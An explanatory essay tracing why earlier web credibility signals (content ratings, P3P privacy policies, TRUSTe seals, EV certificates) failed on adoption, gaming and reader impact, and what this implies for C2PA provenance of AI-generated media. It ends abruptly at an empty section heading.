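# Why earlier web credibility-signal standards stalled, and what that means for AI provenance

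## What credibility signals are and what they need to work

A credibility signal is information attached to web content, or published about it, that helps a person or a program judge how far to trust that content. Examples include the blue tick beside an account name, a fact-checker's verdict under a search result, and a line of hidden code in which a website's owner rates its pages for violence. *Technological Approaches to Improving Credibility Assessment on the Web* (2018), a report by the Credible Web Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines the term as "a small unit of information used in making a credibility assessment". The W3C develops technical standards for the web, but this report is not a standard. Its definition covers features of the content, data about the content, and facts about whoever supplied it.

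Standards bodies, browser makers, fact-checkers and publishers have been building credibility signals since 1995. Most of these schemes disappointed because few websites used them, cheats obtained the favourable signal, or readers didn't change their behaviour. Much current work concerns images, audio and video made with AI, and it depends on the same parties to act.

### From issuer to reader

A credibility signal involves four parties. The issuer creates the signal, and may be a fact-checker, a rating body, a camera, an AI generator or the publisher itself. The publisher puts the content online, and may be a newspaper or an individual with a phone. The consuming platform is the browser, search engine, social network or other software that reads the signal and acts on it or displays it. The reader is the person who reads, watches or listens to the content. One company can play several of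 these roles. Google, for example, makes AI image generators and also runs YouTube.

Suppose somebody asks an AI generator for a picture of a flooded street. According to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed a record of origin in the content their generators produce. The record, called Content Credentials, follows the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. When the person posts the picture to TikTok, TikTok's software checks the file for a record, finds the statement that AI made the picture, and adds a visible label. Someone who sees the label may then not believe the flood happened.

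This can fail at many points. If the person posts a screenshot instead of the original file, the screenshot won't carry the record. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards institute, points out that many platforms strip data from uploads, partly to protect users' privacy. A platform may keep the record but have no software to read it. The reader may miss the label or not know what it means.

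### Differences between signals

A self-declared signal comes from the publisher of the content. It is cheap and can cover the whole web if publishers cooperate, but the W3C Credible Web Community Group warns that such data is "easy to fake" on its own. The group thought it could still be useful where other people can check the statement and where lying has legal or reputational consequences. A third-party signal comes from someone other than the publisher. Someone has to do the checking and pay for it, and in 2018 the group could see no clear business model. The mark that an AI generator leaves in a picture doesn't fit neatly into either category. The generator's maker decides what the mark says, but the publisher holds the file and can often remove the mark before anyone else sees it.

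Signals also differ in who can perceive them. Software can detect a machine-readable mark, but people normally cannot. Such a mark suits a platform sorting millions of uploads, but it doesn't help readers until the platform turns it into a visible label. Labels stamped directly onto a picture don't depend on the platform, but Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that novices can easily remove them and forgers can just as easily add them to pictures where they don't belong.

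People most often miss the difference between origin and truth. A fact-check is a judgement of whether a claim is true, while provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. A genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago still has good provenance when someone reposts it as this morning's news. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". As IPTC explains, software that reads Content Credentials extracts the information the issuer put there and checks that nobody has tampered with it since. It does not examine the picture for traces of AI.

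### Metadata, watermarks, signatures and certificates

Metadata is data about a file, usually stored inside it, such as the time a photograph was taken, the camera model or the editing software. Ordinary metadata has no protection, so anyone who copies the file can change or delete the metadata.

A watermark is a machine-readable mark embedded in the pixels, sound or wording, so it can survive if the metadata is lost. A program called a detector looks for the mark, but it sometimes misses one or reports one that isn't there. Good watermarks withstand cropping and compression, but skilled attackers can remove them, and short texts have very little room for one.

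A digital signature lets a recipient check who vouched for a file and whether it has changed since. The signer's software computes the signature from the file and its metadata with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If someone alters the file or the metadata afterwards, verification fails.

A certificate connects that public key to a name. A certificate authority, usually a company, checks who the applicant is and issues the certificate, and the verifying software keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. Without this step, a forger could generate a key pair and sign as the BBC.

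Content Credentials are signed metadata, sometimes paired with a watermark that lets software find the metadata again after someone has stripped it from the file. The signature shows that the signer attested to the metadata, which is a weaker guarantee than people tend to assume because the metadata may still be wrong. NIST compares this to the work of a notary.

### Adoption

A scheme can be judged by whether publishers and platforms adopt it, whether it resists gaming, and whether it affects readers.

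Many schemes stall at adoption. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, asked why secure versions of basic internet protocols were spreading so slowly. In the simple form of their model, each user bears a fixed cost *c* to adopt a technology and receives a benefit *B(x)*, where *x* is the share of users who have already adopted it. A user adopts only when *B(x)* is greater than *c*. When *x* is close to zero, adopting brings little benefit because few others have done so. Nobody goes first, even if many users would gain if they all joined together. Beyond a tipping point, the benefit exceeds the cost and adoption continues without help.

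Credibility signals are especially hard to get adopted because publishers and platforms are waiting for each other. Publishers gain nothing from attaching a signal that no platform reads, and platforms gain little until more content carries it. Both also face real costs. IPTC says a news publisher that wants to sign its pictures will pay between hundreds and low thousands of dollars or euros a year for the certificate, and that most of the expense lies in fitting the signing system into the newsroom's production process.

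The photography site PetaPixel spent two weeks using a browser extension from the software company Digimarc that displays Content Credentials. In *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), the site called the extension "mostly useless" and blamed the standard's disjointed rollout, not the software. Leica and Nikon had begun adding support for the standard to their cameras in 2022.

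Governments can help a technology spread by subsidising or compelling adopters, and designers can bundle it with something people already want. A technology can also start inside one organisation that benefits even if no one else adopts it. Ozment and Schechter give the example of fax machines, which companies first bought to connect their own offices. Compulsion, the bluntest method, can get a scheme past the tipping point, but some of those who have to comply will pay more than they gain, and they are likely to resist unless someone covers their costs.

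### Resistance to gaming

Gaming means obtaining or imitating a favourable signal without having the quality it is meant to show. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) described when this happens, using the example of an employer who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring them. The employer can see their education, which applicants choose and spend money and effort on. Spence argued that education separates the two groups only if good applicants need less of both to get it.

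In his example, poor workers are worth 1 to the employer and good workers are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a poor worker *y* and a good worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5, a poor worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1 in wages, so only good workers, who spend 0.75 for the same gain, get the education. The employer's belief that educated workers are better therefore turns out to be correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this result.

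Now let education cost everybody *y*/2. At the same threshold both groups enrol, and the employer learns nothing from a diploma.

Many web signals are as easy for dishonest sites to produce as for honest ones. An honest newspaper and a scam site can use the same line of code to declare that they follow high editorial standards. If a search engine rewards the declaration with a better ranking, both will make it. The W3C Credible Web Community Group understood this problem and proposed giving extra weight to features that legitimate publishers can supply more easily than attackers, such as correct grammar and journalistic language, though scammers can now produce correct grammar with almost no effort. The group also expected an arms race in which attackers would use AI to produce text that looked perfect to the assessment software.

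A valid signature does better because it is good evidence of who signed. Signing is easy for the BBC and practically impossible for an impostor without the BBC's secret key. But a signature is poor evidence of honesty, because a propagandist can buy a certificate for the same price a newspaper pays and sign falsehoods with it. Spence allowed for this by noting that a characteristic can work as a signal for some jobs and not others, because the difficulty of acquiring it may be related to one kind of ability and not another.

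Employers eventually find out how well the people they hire work, and correct any mistaken beliefs about diplomas. Readers who believe a false story may never find out that it was false, so they can keep trusting a worthless badge for a long time.

The incentives are reversed for a mark that means "made by AI". Someone passing off a fake as a photograph wants to avoid or remove the mark, and if it is stored in the metadata, taking a screenshot is enough to remove it. Young and colleagues also describe the opposite attack, in which someone adds false signs of AI to a genuine picture to discredit it.

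### Effect on readers

A signal can be widespread and hard to fake and still make no difference, because readers may overlook or misread it. They may also do the opposite of what was intended. The W3C Credible Web Community Group cites a report from Facebook that warnings on debunked stories had led more people to read and spread the stories. NIST identifies a risk of false reassurance, where people trust content in a misleading context after it passes a technical check.

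Some signals work without readers noticing them. If a search engine ranks a page lower because of a poor rating, fewer people see the page, whatever they would have thought of the rating. What people come across therefore matters as well as what they believe, and a scheme may do well on one and badly on the other.

### What a missing signal means

Most of what people see online carries no signal, either because nobody made one or because somebody removed it. In the 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA) asked websites to rate themselves for the protection of children. Archer, who worked there, recalls in *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail* that a filter could only accept all unlabelled pages or block them all. Ozment and Schechter describe the same problem in email, where Bob receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery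 if Alice signs everything she sends, but it may well be hers if she has never signed anything, so Bob cannot decide until he knows which is true.

How much readers can infer from a missing signal depends on how common the signal is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are AI-made, the other 900 are photographs, and no image carries a false label.

| Images that carry a signal | Images without one | AI-made images among those | Chance that an image without a signal is AI-made |
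|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 60 of the 100 AI-made images | 940 | 40 | about 4% |
| 18 of the 900 photographs (2%) | 982 | 100 | about 10% |
| 810 of the 900 photographs (90%) | 190 | 100 | about 53% |
| 60 AI-made images and 810 photographs | 130 | 40 | about 31% |

If 10% of images are AI-made, marking 60% of those lowers the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made to about 4%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the unmarked 40% are not a random sample. People who intend to deceive have the strongest reason to remove a mark or to use a generator that adds none.

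When only 2% of photographs are signed, an unsigned image is almost exactly as likely to be AI-made as any image picked at random, so a reader learns almost nothing from the missing signature. Even if 90% were signed, which would take an enormous change in cameras, software and habits, suspecting every unsigned image would be wrong nearly half the time. Among 900 photographs and 100 unsigned AI-made images, for example, 90 of the 190 unsigned images would be genuine photographs. Many of those would probably come from the freelancers and eyewitnesses who, as NIST observes, are less likely to have the tools or knowledge to sign their work.

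The organisations promoting Content Credentials do not quite agree on how readers should treat media without them. IPTC hopes that the absence of a record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. C2PA says "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such media, and adds that it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which unsigned work is universally trusted less. C2PA's answer is safer at present levels of signing, because IPTC's approach would work only if nearly every honest photographer signed their work, including those with old phones and no newsroom support.

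## Content ratings and privacy labels, 1995–2010

Archer recalls that the W3C's first major piece of standards work was a format for labelling web pages so that parents could control what their children saw. The US Congress instead tried to outlaw "indecent" speech online with the Communications Decency Act, which the Supreme Court struck down in June 1997. Resnick and Miller (1996) argued in *PICS* that any rule about what people may publish would be too strict for some families and too lax for others. They wanted to leave publishing unrestricted and let software on the receiving end block whatever a particular parent, school or employer objected to.

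### How PICS labels worked

PICS, the Platform for Internet Content Selection, standardized the format of labels but not their vocabulary. Resnick and Miller compared it to specifying where a label goes on a package and in what font, without specifying its wording.

A rating service first published a file describing its categories and scales. A service based on American film ratings would have one category, running from 0 for G to 4 for NC-17. Someone then rated a page and produced a label containing the web address of the rating service, the address of the page, and the scores. The scores in one sample label were `l 3 s 2 v 0`, meaning 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. The filter compared the scores with the limits a parent had set to decide whether to show or block the page.

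Publishers could label their own pages by putting the label in a page's hidden header or having their server send it with the page. If a publisher refused or might lie, others could supply labels through a label bureau, a server that gave out only labels. A filter would check an address with the bureau before opening it, so the Simon Wiesenthal Center could label neo-Nazi sites without their owners' cooperation. A label could also carry a digital signature and a fingerprint of the page, much as Content Credentials now do for pictures.

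Few third-party raters appeared, probably because the web already had more than a million sites and was adding hundreds a day. Self-rating was cheaper, and one vocabulary, RSACi, soon became the most widely used. The Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC), a non-profit that rated video games, had adapted it from its own system in 1996. *Ratings for news sites?* (Lasica, 1997) described the procedure. A site's owner filled in a form on RSAC's website about sex, nudity, violence and language, received a tag with a score from 0 to 4 for each, and pasted it into the page. The guidelines were so specific that calling a police officer a "pig" earned a 3 for language.

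Microsoft built a filter called Content Advisor into Internet Explorer 3 and shipped the RSACi vocabulary with it. Parents moved a slider for each category and locked the settings with a password. According to W3C's *Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS)* page, if a page had no label, the browser looked for a general one on the site's home page. Netscape promised support too, which would bring the share of browsers that could read ratings above 90%. RSACi therefore had the support of the major browser makers almost from the start, but it lacked labelled pages. By October 1997, according to Lasica, 43,000 sites had rated themselves.

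### News sites and the free-speech objection

News was especially hard to rate. When MSNBC began scoring its stories late in 1996, an editor had to review each one, and readers complained when reports of bombings and murders carried a 0 for violence. MSNBC stopped scoring in March 1997. A trade group of online publishers then proposed a separate "news" label that would exempt news sites from scoring, and RSAC agreed. But someone would have had to decide which sites counted as news. RSAC's director, Stephen Balkam, said the label was for "legitimate, objective news", which left out magazines of opinion such as *Salon* and *Slate*.

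Time Inc. refused any involvement in the proposed news label. The managing editor of the *Wall Street Journal* said that if there had to be one, sites should award it to themselves. On 28 August 1997, representatives of about 25 news organisations voted almost unanimously to drop the idea and oppose all ratings for news sites. By the next day, the *Journal* had removed the ratings from its entire site. A parent who blocked unrated pages would now also block much of the mainstream American press.

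Civil-liberties groups had a broader complaint. That August, the American Civil Liberties Union, which had won the case against the Communications Decency Act, published a white paper called *Fahrenheit 451.2*. It predicted that one rating system would come to dominate, that browsers would block unrated pages by default, and that search engines would omit those pages from results. Finally, it predicted, governments would make rating compulsory and mis-rating a crime. The president of the search engine Lycos had reportedly already challenged its rivals to exclude unrated sites, and a US senator had announced a bill to punish people who mis-rated theirs.

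The ACLU's best example was Kiyoshi Kuromiya, whose site gave safer-sex advice in street language, partly for teenagers. He could hand out the same text on any street corner without a label, but online, filters would treat it as pornography if he rated it explicit and block it as unrated if he didn't rate it.

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, was more worried about who would control the filter. A parent could set one up on the family computer, but an employer, an internet provider or a national government could install the same software on the network, and users might never know what it blocked.

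Defenders replied that PICS was neutral and voluntary, that each household could choose its own raters, and that the alternative was a law that applied to everyone. The magazine Reason added that the Supreme Court would almost certainly reject compulsory ratings, and that without compulsion the ACLU's scenario was hard to imagine. This is a fairly good answer for American parents, but it does little to address Lessig's point, because Resnick and Miller had listed among PICS's possible users governments that wanted to block foreign material. Netscape's policy counsel told Lasica that if Singapore or China chose to set up massive filters, "it's their right".

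So few sites ended up carrying ratings that browsers could not sensibly block unrated sites by default. Archer says free-speech campaigners later dropped their attack and came to see self-labelling as relatively open, because the publisher's description went straight to the parent. By then the shortage of labels was a much bigger problem than censorship.

### Why ICRA failed

RSAC was close to shutting down by the end of the 1990s. Money from the European Union and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung helped turn it into the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which replaced the 0-to-4 scales with yes-or-no statements, such as whether a site showed bare breasts or offered gambling. Big technology companies joined ICRA and politicians approved of it, but it still failed. Archer, who had worked on it for more than eight years and accepted part of the blame, explained why in *ICRAfail*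 (2009).

ICRA's staff used to say, when pressed, that the database held about 100,000 sites. Archer would be surprised if as many as 10,000 ever carried a label. Most people who generated a label never put it on their site, and many of those who did soon took it off. His figure is a guess, because ICRA could not crawl the web to count labels, but he was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to understate it. RSACi's figure of 43,000 may have been inflated in the same way if it counted completed forms.

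Archer blames the shortage on ICRA having no good answer to the question "why bother?" Labelling honestly took work. Richard Clayton, a long-standing critic, had worked at the internet provider Demon in the 1990s. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Web content labelling*, he recalled a colleague there agonising over how to score pages about Guy Fawkes that mentioned interrogation methods in 1605 and the punishment for treason. Few webmasters would spend money on such questions for a small minority of visitors. *The Sun* labelled its topless pictures correctly but gave all its news pages the same low scores, even on a day when the lead story was about the rape of a child.

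Most of the companies on ICRA's board never labelled their sites. The subject came up at almost every board meeting Archer attended, and each representative would promise to see what they could do. Senior engineers would agree that labelling was possible but say they needed someone else's approval, and Archer would hear no more. Adding even an invisible line to a famous website required more authority than the board members had. Outsiders asked why they should label their sites if ICRA's own backers didn't.

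Because so few pages had labels, a parent who turned on a filter had to either block all unlabelled pages or allow them all. ICRA hoped to solve this by persuading the 100 most popular sites to label themselves, since they accounted for so much of people's browsing. The plan was sensible, but ICRA never came close to reaching that target.

The filters were poor. Microsoft kept Content Advisor in its browser for years but never upgraded it for ICRA's vocabulary as planned. When Microsoft asked for an updated file in 2006, it also asked whether ICRA knew how the program worked, because everyone who had built it had left. ICRA had to write its own filter. One member company and then another put up about £30,000, which was far too little for consumer software, and more than one user had to reformat a hard drive after installing the filter.

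Anyone who got the filter running had to make 46 decisions about what to allow. ICRA had expected churches and child-welfare groups to publish ready-made settings, but almost none did. If a single pornographic page slipped through, the organisation that published the settings would take the blame.

More money might not have saved the scheme. Archer came to think that very few parents would have used label-based filtering even if every site had carried a label. Customers at the time often turned down filtered access even when internet providers offered it for free. Parents worried more about bullying and grooming than about nudity, and they tended to think that someone else, usually the provider, should keep the internet safe.

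#### Labels for the sake of a link

Surprisingly few sites lied in their labels. Adult sites didn't want children as visitors, and family sites didn't want to be mistaken for something else, so both had little reason to mislabel. Archer still concluded that any future scheme must check its labels, because parents and advertisers would never trust unchecked ones. ICRA tried this late in its history, charging $35 a site, and some sites signed up.

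ICRA's most successful recruitment drive attracted webmasters mainly because it raised their Google ranking. For $100 a year, a small company that labelled its site could become an associate member, and ICRA would list it with a link. About 400 joined, nearly all of them for the link. Thousands of labelled sites linked to ICRA, so Google ranked its pages highly, and a link from ICRA raised a member's ranking too. Many members were adult sites, and when another safety organisation objected, Archer put a page in front of the list that asked visitors what they were willing to see. The list's ranking collapsed, and most members left and quickly removed their labels.

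#### POWDER

Archer had also hoped that a better format would give people more reasons to label. In 2005 ICRA replaced PICS with its own format, which could carry many kinds of description besides child-protection ratings. Archer knows of only two programs that ever read the new format. Both were ICRA's, and one converted the new labels back into PICS labels.

The proper replacement for PICS was the Protocol for Web Description Resources, or POWDER, which let a rater describe groups of pages more flexibly. Archer planned to use it to let many people label the same page, each with a reputation score. The W3C approved POWDER on 1 September 2009, a year after ICRA had effectively closed. The W3C now directs developers to POWDER instead of PICS, but Archer assumes in his later essay that his readers have never heard of it.

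### The adult industry's single tag

One label of the period, "restricted to adults" (RTA), did spread. During George W. Bush's presidency, operators of American adult sites were fighting a proposal for a separate .xxx domain, which they feared would lead to compulsory labelling and then to their sites being confined to that domain. Many already used ICRA's labels but found the detailed questions cumbersome. They worked with a trade body to devise RTA, which had no categories to fill in. Every page on every site carried the same code, `RTA-5042-1996-1400-1577-RTA`. The numbers have no meaning and only give filters a longer string to search for.

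Archer calls the tag technically naive, and it belonged to no recognised standard. He does not say how many sites used it, but he reports a great deal of success within the industry and lists filtering products that recognised it.

The sites had a political reason to adopt the tag, since it helped them argue that the law needn't force them to label. Adding it took a minute, required no judgement about individual pages, and turned away few visitors they wanted. Filter makers already used lists of addresses and automatic analysis of pages, so a site without the tag was no harder to classify than before. They could use the tag as an extra signal even when most of the web didn't have it, whereas ICRA's filter relied on labels alone.

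The tag worked for a narrow purpose. It could not help parents distinguish violence from nudity, and it depended on publishers who did not mind having their pages blocked.

### P3P and the reward for a favourable policy

Websites had a stronger reason to take part in the W3C's next labelling scheme, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). Work on it began in 1997, when American companies were hoping to avoid a privacy law by regulating themselves, and the W3C published the finished standard in April 2002. A website would publish its privacy policy as a file of mostly multiple-choice answers about what information it collected, what it used the information for, who received it and how long it kept it. The visitor's browser would compare the answers with the visitor's preferences and warn the visitor of any conflict.

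*P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) found P3P policies on 10% of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches, and on 21% for shopping searches. Adoption was slow for a five-year-old standard, but ICRA never reached a comparable level. The same researchers found that most P3P policies disagreed somewhere with the site's human-readable policy. In some cases the wording was ambiguous, and in others the two versions meant completely different things.

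#### How Internet Explorer decided which cookies to block

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, for example to keep the visitor logged in. Advertisers also use cookies to follow people from site to site. Fetching a full P3P file for every cookie would have slowed browsing, so the standard let sites send a summary, called a compact policy, with the cookie. The summary was a string of short codes called tokens. `TEL` meant that the site might use the information for telemarketing, `IND` that it might keep it indefinitely, and `NID` that it kept nothing that could identify the visitor.

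Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 used these compact policies to decide which cookies to accept. Under the default settings, which most people never changed, the browser was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site the person is visiting, usually an advertiser. It rejected them if they came without a compact policy, or with one stating that the company used personal information without offering a choice. If the site itself sent an unfavourable policy, the browser deleted the site's cookies at the end of the session.

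An advertiser that tracked people without asking them had its cookies blocked if it sent no compact policy or described its practices truthfully, but not if it sent a favourable policy. A false favourable policy was no harder to send than a true one, so in Spence's terms it could not separate careful companies from careless ones.

The browser made evasion even easier. It searched each compact policy for particular unfavourable combinations of tokens, but it ignored any token it didn't recognise and never checked whether the required ones were present, so a policy made up entirely of unrecognised tokens passed. In 2009 Facebook's entire compact policy was the word `HONK`, and Amazon's was `AMZN`.

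#### The Carnegie Mellon study

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) measured how common this was. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, compiled 55,636 web addresses. Most came from the records of a privacy search engine that Cranor's group ran. The researchers added advertising networks, the 100 most visited sites, and sites with a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe. In August 2010 their software visited every address and collected compact policies from 33,139 of them.

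The researchers looked for mistakes that software can find in the string itself, because checking whether each policy was true would have meant reading thousands of privacy statements and knowing what the companies really did. These mistakes were invalid tokens, missing required tokens, and tokens that contradict each other, such as a promise to store nothing next to a statement that the site stores data indefinitely.

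The researchers found at least one such error in 11,176 compact policies, or 34%. Some companies run many addresses under one domain name, and six domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies, so the researchers also counted each domain once for every distinct policy. By that count, 4,696 out of 19,820, or 24%, had errors. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had a compact policy, and 21 of those policies contained errors. The standard also requires every site with a compact policy to publish a full one, and 79% had not.

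Internet Explorer would have left cookies unblocked for 98% of the faulty policies and about 99% of all the policies in the sample, correct ones included. The filter was therefore catching almost none of the sites that sent a policy. Because the two rates are so close, the 98% figure doesn't prove that the faults were deliberate.

Copied strings are better evidence of evasion. The string `CAO PSA OUR` appeared 2,756 times, although it lacks several required tokens. The researchers traced it to Microsoft's own support website, which recommended it to developers whose pages had stopped working because Internet Explorer was blocking their cookies. Only 31 of the sites that used it had a full policy.

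Another string came from a 2002 blog post at the technical publisher O'Reilly, where it was promoted as a way to get a cookie past any privacy setting. It appeared 4,360 times. The researchers read the privacy pages of 30 sites that used it. They found no written policy on 15, and none of the policies they found properly matched the string.

The O'Reilly string follows all the format's rules, so the study counted those 4,360 policies as free of errors. If most of them are as false as the 30 that the researchers checked, the share of bad compact policies in the sample is closer to 47% than to 34%. But some of the faulty policies resulted from innocent slips, such as two letters in the wrong order. The sample was also not drawn randomly from the web, so neither percentage applies to websites in general.

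Leon and colleagues suggested that Internet Explorer should treat faulty policies as unfavourable. Sites would then have had to fix the errors that the browser could detect, but they could still have lied. The researchers acknowledged this, warning that less detectable errors might increase, and thought that only regulators could make the policies reliable. At a W3C workshop in 2002, regulators from several countries had agreed that a P3P policy was a binding statement to consumers. By 2010, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had brought no cases over one. World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a history of privacy self-regulation, notes that neither P3P itself nor any trade association provided a way to enforce the standard.

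### Privacy seals and adverse selection

In the Carnegie Mellon study, 134 of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites with compact policies had errors in those policies. This 34% error rate was the same as in the whole sample. TRUSTe evidently wasn't checking the compact policies, though a certifier that inspects sites before vouching for them should be more reliable than a browser that accepts whatever policy it receives.

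TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals, the badges that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such programmes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. To get a seal, a site paid up to $7,999 a year, described its own practices to TRUSTe, published a privacy policy and agreed to a complaints procedure. Since TRUSTe's income came from the sites it approved, it had little financial reason to reject applicants.

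Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether certified sites deserved more trust than others. Adverse selection happens when the most eager buyers are the ones the seller should least want, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance. Dishonest sites have a lot to gain from a seal that reassures visitors, so they will seek it more often than honest sites if the certifier doesn't check applicants closely. Edelman showed with a short calculation that a seal should raise a rational visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

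Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded programs, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most popular sites. He did the same for BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor run by the Better Business Bureau.

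| Group of sites | Number of sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine's privacy programme | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Not certified by BBBOnLine's privacy programme | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that a site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. TRUSTe sites still did significantly worse when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, and when he separately allowed for popularity and type of domain. These checks addressed the possibility that certified sites did worse because they tend to be large and complicated, and so have more ways to fail an automatic test.

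BBBOnLine's members looked better than average, but the group had only three bad sites, so the difference isn't statistically significant. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and examined them in detail, which made certification slow. It had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants.

Edelman suggested that sites kept paying for a badge that meant so little because visitors learn slowly, so later members benefited from the reputation of TRUSTe's respectable founding members. Using old membership lists, he found no untrustworthy sites among the 61 members of July 1998, about 2% in 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 members by January 2006. He had no ratings from the earlier years and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them, so the trend is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table.

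TRUSTe answered that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool with no authority on privacy, and that it sometimes condemned sites unfairly. TRUSTe also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named had left the programme, and that a third had never been certified but was listed because of a database error. This matters somewhat because Edelman took his data from TRUSTe's lists, though publishing a wrong list also reflects poorly on a certifier.

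TRUSTe was right that the two organisations measured different things. Its rules allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week if the site's privacy policy permitted it. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that visitors took the seal as a sign of generally decent behaviour and didn't know about such distinctions. That seems right, and it is also why sites bought the seal.

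The FTC did not act against TRUSTe until November 2014, when it charged that the company had told the public it re-examined every certified company each year but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also said TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive expressed regret that it had fallen short of its own standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

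The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order banned further misrepresentations, required TRUSTe to keep detailed records of its work on children's privacy for ten years, and made the company pay $200,000, less than $200 for each review it had skipped.

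## Identity badges in browsers and on social media, 2007–2025

TRUSTe sold a badge without checking its clients closely enough. Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which certificate authorities began selling in 2007, came with much better checks but still did very little for visitors, even though browsers displayed the result next to the web address.

### What an EV certificate verified

A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. The ordinary kind, domain-validated (DV), only requires the applicant to prove control of the web address, and the certificate authority may never learn who the applicant is. A fake bank can get a DV certificate for its own address as easily as a real bank can.

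For an EV certificate, the authority also checked that the applicant was a registered company in good standing, that it seemed to be a real business with a genuine address and phone number, and that the person placing the order was authorized to do so. The PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?*, an article from the certificate industry, compares these steps to banks' checks on new customers. Bank of America's certificate listed its state of incorporation, company registration number and place of business.

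The checks normally took days or weeks, and sites paid extra for them. In return, most browsers showed the company's legal name and country beside the address. A phisher, who imitates a trusted site to steal passwords or card numbers, could copy PayPal's login page exactly but wasn't supposed to be able to get a certificate in PayPal's name. The plan relied on visitors to notice the missing name and leave, which was a weakness because the rest of the page looked right.

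A verified name also did not show that a company was honest, because a fraudster can register a company and get a certificate that states its name accurately. Under the industry's own guidelines, EV was not meant to establish that a certificate's holder was law-abiding, trustworthy or safe.

Two researchers showed that even the company name could mislead. One obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", so the browser displayed those words as if it had verified the site. The other, Ian Carroll, registered a "Stripe, Inc" in a different US state from the well-known payments company and got a certificate for it. Company names only have to be unique within one register, and browsers displayed the country but not the state. In *Extended Validation Certificates are (Really, Really) Dead*, Hunt, a security trainer and blogger, puts the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for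 the certificate. Comodo, which had issued the certificate, revoked it but later apologised because Carroll had followed the rules. Another authority, DigiCert, had refused to issue him one, citing "risk factors".

Honest companies' names could also be confusing. Visitors to the personal finance site Mint saw the name of its owner, "Intuit Inc.", and had to know that this was correct.

### Google's 2019 experiment

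Laboratory studies in the 2000s suggested that people ignored the EV badge, but the studies used a few dozen participants and browser designs that soon went out of date. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested the badge on people during their normal browsing. The researchers worked at Google, which could switch the badge off remotely in its Chrome browser.

The researchers hid the badge from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. People without the badge saw only the padlock that marks an encrypted connection. The researchers checked whether people left a page sooner, reloaded it, submitted forms, downloaded files, or let Chrome fill in a saved credit card number. Most of these measures used data from 15 to 28 January 2019. If the badge reassured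 people, those who couldn't see it should have become more cautious.

| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Badge shown | Badge hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
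| Site information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects on the other measures. For saved cards, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 percentage points less use without the badge to 2.0 points more.

Clicking the badge or the padlock opened the information panel. People who saw the badge opened the panel far more often, but hardly ever did anything more in it. Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether the badge made people curious or was big enough to attract stray clicks.

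The researchers also looked separately at the 20 most-visited sites with EV certificates. Six showed some difference between the groups, but with 60 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. Only one site still showed a difference after they corrected for this. People who couldn't see its badge visited it 14.3 times on average, compared with 18.6 times for people who could. This is the study's best evidence that the badge mattered to anyone, but the researchers could not adjust the visit counts for how much each person browsed overall, and they did not name the site.

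#### What the experiment could not test

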